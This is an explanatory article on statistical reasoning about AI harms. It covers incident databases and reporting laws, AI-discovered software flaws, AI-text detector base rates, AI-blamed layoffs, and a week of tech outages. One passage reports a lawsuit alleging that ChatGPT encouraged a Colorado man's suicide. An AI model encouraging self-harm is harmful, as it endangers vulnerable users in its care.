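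Surveys don't rely on news reports to count incidents. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has a clear denominator and shows a much flatter trend than the news-based counts. But organisations report only the incidents they know of and are willing to admit, and a survey of businesses misses most scams against the public.

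### New reporting laws

A law that requires companies to report incidents can suddenly increase the share that gets recorded. Suppose AI developers have 20 serious incidents every year, and 5 of them normally become public. If a new law raises that to 18, the count more than triples even though nothing has become more dangerous.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. Any count that includes these reports could change abruptly at each date. New York's shorter deadline may also lead to more false alarms, because companies have less time to investigate. If a company reports the same incident to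 both states, adding the states' totals counts it twice.

The breaks should appear only in counts of incidents that reporting laws cover. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. Analysts can therefore use minor incidents, or those at smaller companies, as a comparison group. If counts rise at a law's start date only for the incidents it covers, reporting is the likely reason. In the Poisson model, analysts can add a term that switches on at that date for those incidents only.

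The law can also discourage companies from recording harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a company's written account of the harm its AI caused may be used against it in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. If AI developers respond by keeping fewer records, voluntary reports could fall while harm rises.

A change in a database's methods can also change its incident count. The OECD monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, so a jump around that date could come from the new method rather than from more incidents. The OECD is applying the new method to its older records, which is the right remedy, but counts from before and after the switch can't be reliably compared until that work is finished.

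### Harms that are hard to miss

Another approach is to count only harms so severe that someone would have noticed them in any year. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the police and local newspapers will almost certainly find out, as they would have in 2020, so more media attention can hardly raise the chance that the death is noticed. Researchers can track this count over time with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which rates the severity of each incident across 13 kinds of harm.

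Severe incidents are much rarer, so changes in their number have a large margin of error. If deaths rose from 10 to 15 in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.7 to 3.3, so the data would be consistent with either a fall or a tripling in the underlying rate.

People can also know about a death without knowing AI's part in it. A Colorado man died by suicide in November 2025, and a lawsuit in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Without the lawsuit, the death would probably not have entered the database. As more families and lawyers think to read a dead person's chats, they will find more such cases even if these deaths become no more common. Crash counts are therefore more consistent over time than suicide counts, though they don't measure harm from chatbots.

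### Software flaws: when AI does the finding

AI directly raises the chance that software flaws are noticed, because researchers use it to search code for mistakes. By mid-November 2026, researchers and others had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Adjusted for the shorter period, the annual rate was about 2.3 times that of 2025, or more. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

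Worse software alone probably can't explain the rise in Microsoft's count of security flaws. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), by the news site Krebs on Security, reports that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. That is over 12 times the monthly average of any earlier year, and Microsoft's programs cannot have become that much more faulty in so short a time. The company credits language models for the volume. AI therefore raised the count, because fewer flaws would be on record without it. But most of those flaws may have existed for years, and finding them before attackers do gives defenders a chance to fix them.

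Clubic also reports that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This may sound reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled count is a doubled number:

2025: 1.4% of fewer than 50,000 = fewer than 700 exploited flaws

2026: 1.4% of more than 100,000 = more than 1,400 exploited flaws

Something must have changed besides AI uncovering old flaws that attackers would never have used. If that were the only change, the number of flaws exploited would have stayed the same and the share exploited would have halved to about 0.7%.

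Attackers may also be using AI to find flaws and write code that exploits them. Publishing a flaw can help them too, by showing them where to look before everyone has installed the fix. Fixes can be slow to arrive. In a public list of flaws found with Anthropic's AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Whether attackers use AI themselves or exploit published flaws that AI helped find, the extra attacks are real and AI contributed to them.

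Alternatively, the number of attacks may not have doubled. The count of exploited flaws includes only recorded cases, and security firms may have become better at spotting attacks, perhaps by using AI to read their logs. Companies might also be writing more software, with or without AI, which would give attackers more flaws to exploit even if programmers made mistakes at the same rate. The reassuring reading is less certain because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws from late 2026 than those from 2025, so the 2026 share could still rise.

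Researchers could separate some of these explanations by looking at programs whose code has not changed since, say, 2022. A rise in the flaws found in these programs must come from better or more intensive searching. If attackers also exploit more flaws in them, new code cannot explain that increase. Comparing how many organisations each attack hit would then help to show whether attacks had increased or security firms had only become better at detecting them.

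## Base rates and the attribution of single events

A teacher with one suspicious essay, or a reader of one layoff announcement, has to judge a single case, whereas counts of incidents and software flaws cover thousands of events. The base rate, meaning how often AI is the cause in cases of that kind, matters as much to that judgement as the evidence from the case.

### Bayes' rule and AI-text detectors

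Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the odds of a claim:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

Suppose, with invented rates, that an AI-text detector flags 80% of the essays students wrote with AI and 2% of the essays they wrote alone. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 80/2 = 40. The table applies these rates to a year group of 1,000 students who hand in one essay each.

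| Share who used AI | Users flagged | Non-users flagged | Share of flagged students who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 98% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first row, the odds that a student used AI are 1 to 49 before the flag. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 40 gives 40 to 49, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would drop to 16, and 25% of the flagged students in that row would have used AI.

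When AI use is common, a clean result is also weaker evidence that a student did not use AI than it appears. In the last row, the detector misses 100 users and correctly clears 490 non-users, so 17% of the unflagged students used AI.

Schools can estimate the base rate from the flags themselves. If a detector flags 2% of essays written without AI, 80% of those written with it, and 9.8% of all essays, the share written with AI is (9.8 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 10%. A detector can therefore show roughly how many students in a year group used AI even when it is too unreliable to justify accusing any one of them. The estimate depends on knowing the detector's error rates for that kind of essay. A school can measure false positives by running the detector on essays from before November 2022, when any flag is almost certainly a mistake, but it needs many of them. By the rule of three, if something has not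 happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so a detector that flags none of 300 old essays could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

A second flag on the same student is weaker evidence than the first, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will probably trigger the detector repeatedly. Two flags would have a likelihood ratio of 40 × 40 = 1,600 only if the detector's errors were independent.

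### Employers who name AI as the reason for layoffs

An employer's explanation for a layoff also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often employers name AI when something else was the reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. Employers named AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

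That 21% is consistent with AI having caused 5% of the cuts or 35% of them. Suppose AI caused 5%, and employers named it for 60% of those cuts and for 19% of the cuts that had other causes. They would then name AI for 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 19% ≈ 21% of all cuts. The likelihood ratio would be 60/19 ≈ 3.2, and AI would have caused only about 14% of the cuts for which employers blamed it. If employers instead never blamed AI falsely, and named it for 60% of the cuts it caused, the same 21% would mean that AI caused 35% of all cuts.

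Employers have some reasons to blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than other explanations (Fortune, 2026). It also suspected some firms of using AI to cover up past over-hiring. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab suggested that companies may also prefer to blame AI because blaming tariffs could bring political trouble (Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*).

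It is less clear that companies gain from attributing layoffs to AI. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of announcements by American public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor became sharply more negative. Still, a manager who expects investors to approve has a motive to name AI, even if that expectation is wrong.

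Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing the legally required notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, which technology, according to the National Law Review. In roughly the first year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of the employers named AI (Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*).

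None of the 162 employers named AI on the form, so by the rule of three, probably fewer than 2% of such employers would. Challenger's 21% is a share of job cuts, so a few very large companies could account for most of it, and they may not have filed notices in New York. Employers also have less to gain from naming AI on the form, because it goes to a labour department and not to investors. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes an employment lawyer who says the state has given no clear guidance on what counts. If employers rarely tick the box even when AI is a cause, a blank box has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that AI played no part.

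The reasons employers give for job cuts also change faster than AI's ability to replace workers could. According to *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026), AI was the leading reason in May for the third month in a row. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts (3% of the total) to AI in October and 20,992 (28%) in November, about 17 times as many.

A single company may account for much of November's jump. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, cited AI as one reason it plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger counted them under AI, one multi-year plan accounts for more than half of the month's AI total.

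Labour statistics can't show how many employers are telling the truth when they blame AI for job cuts. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, says that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse (Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)). She is right, but the employers' claims could also be true. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 142,393 cuts are less than 0.1% of them. Even if AI had caused every cut, there would be far too few to show up in the household survey behind the best-known studies that found no effect.

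Surveys of executives come closer to separating what employers say from what they have done. In one survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60% said they had cut staff in anticipation of savings from AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use (Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*). Like a hiring freeze, a cut made in anticipation can be an effect of AI, but it isn't evidence that AI can do the work. A survey of 350 executives at large companies by the research firm Gartner found that many had reduced their workforce regardless of AI adoption (reported in Angelo, 2026).

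A better test would compare companies that blame AI for job cuts with similar companies that give other reasons, and check which of them had introduced AI into the jobs they cut. From July 2027, California will require employers to say when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, but at first those notices will only add to the record of reasons employers give.

### The largest of many changes

Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their most on record, and consumer products companies had their highest total since at least 2012. Challenger tracks 30 industries. If each industry's highest total were equally likely to fall in any of the 179 months from January 2012 to November 2026, about 30 × 12/179 = 2 industries would have their highest month in any given year by chance. Two in the same month is less likely, though a weak economy can increase job cuts in several industries at once.

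Courses and occupations are far more numerous, so their extremes are larger. If *n* changes are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the largest exceeds *x* standard deviations is

1 − Φ(x)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Setting this to 50% gives the size of a typical largest change:

| Number of courses | Typical largest rise, in standard deviations |
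|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Suppose a university has 300 courses, and each course's failure rate averages 8% but varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 points. In a typical year, the worst course will have a failure rate of about 8 + 2.8 × 4 = 19%, even though nothing has changed. Someone who looked only at that course would calculate that a rate this high had about a 1 in 400 chance of occurring. A rise would have to exceed about 3.6 standard deviations, or 14 points, to have only a 5% chance of occurring by chance anywhere among the 300 courses.

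Most extreme failure rates occur in small courses. If the true failure rate is 8%, the observed rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in a class of 20, compared with 1.4 points in a class of 400.

The course that makes the news will usually look better the next year. If *r* is the correlation between courses' failure rates in one year and the next, the expected rate is

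next year = average + r × (this year − average)

If the differences between courses are pure chance, *r* is 0, and the course at 19% should return to 8%. If half of the variation is lasting, *r* is 0.5 and the expected rate is 13.5%. Because of this regression to the mean, a dean who banned chatbots in the worst course would see its failure rate fall by 5.5 to 11 points even if the ban had no effect. The same problem applies to any remedy Berkeley tries in CS 10 after its unusual spring. If a remedy were applied to a randomly chosen half of the worst courses, the other half would show how much improvement to expect without it.

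### A week of outages

Clusters in time can mislead in the same way. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit seven large organisations: Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. On 18 November the magazine The Week published Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026), whose title presupposes that AI played a role.

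Independent events do not spread themselves out evenly. If they occur at an average rate of λ a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* in a particular week:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Nobody keeps an official count of outages prominent enough for such a list, so the table tries three average rates.

| Average per week | Seven or more in one week named in advance | In some calendar week of the year | In some seven-day stretch of the year |
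|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 21% | 59% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% | 99% |

Nobody picked out that week beforehand. It drew attention because of its seven outages, as any other week with seven would have. People who find the week suspicious tend to have the first of these percentages in mind, but that figure applies to a week chosen in advance. The last column is the fairest comparison, because 11 November was a Wednesday and the seven outages fall in two calendar weeks.

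Even the last column may make the cluster look too surprising. Once journalists are writing about outages, they also report smaller ones, and a sign-in problem on Marriott's website and app might not have made national news in a quiet month. A run of bank failures or train crashes would also have prompted people to look for a common cause. If ten kinds of trouble each have a 10% chance of clustering in a given year, the chance of at least one cluster is 65%.

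How strongly the cluster supports a common cause, which need not be AI, depends on the unknown average rate of such outages. If they average two a week, chance alone produces a cluster like this in 59% of years, so even a common cause that was certain to produce one would give a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.59 = 1.7. If they average one a week, the ratio could be as high as 45.

The evidence about the individual outages points to separate causes. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the five companies also said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, according to a person familiar with the incident, but that was not one of the seven outages.) Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing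 in the summer, JPMorgan to a software bug that affected its hardware, and Apple to an internal update. These too are stated reasons, from organisations that would rather not admit to an attack. But customers, regulators and outside engineers can scrutinise them, so they deserve more trust than a reason for a layoff that nobody can check.

### Involved, necessary, or made more likely

Separate failures can still share an indirect connection with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Organisations hurried to install fixes, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this work caused some limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA said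 only that its classified network had gone offline "during scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements can be true if the maintenance included the patches.

If Clayton is right, AI was involved in the NSA outage, because it helped to find flaws whose repair took the network down. This is the weakest claim one could make about AI's role, since it does not establish that an AI system malfunctioned or that the outage would not have happened without AI. Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from "AI / agents", but AI could still have been involved in this way, because the company did not say what its summer network fix was for.

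AI was necessary for the outage only if the network would have stayed up on 17 November without it. That would be false if human researchers would have found the PHP flaws by then anyway, or if some other change during the same maintenance would have brought the network down. Settling this would require the NSA's maintenance logs and a judgement about how soon people would have found the flaws without AI.

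AI could also have made an outage more likely without anyone being able to tell whether it was necessary in this case. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of taking a network down, and AI-found flaws raise the number of patches in a month from 10 to 30. The chance of at least one outage rises from 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% to 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%. If the extra patches never prevent an outage, the chance that AI was necessary for an outage in such a month is

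(26 − 9.6) / 26 = 63%

In 100 months with outages, about 63 would have had none without AI, but the totals do not show which 63.

The assumption that extra patches never prevent an outage is doubtful, because people install patches to prevent attacks. If a patch stops an attack that would have taken the network down in December, AI has caused one outage and prevented another. Whether AI has made the NSA's network less reliable overall therefore depends partly on the attacks that the patches prevented.
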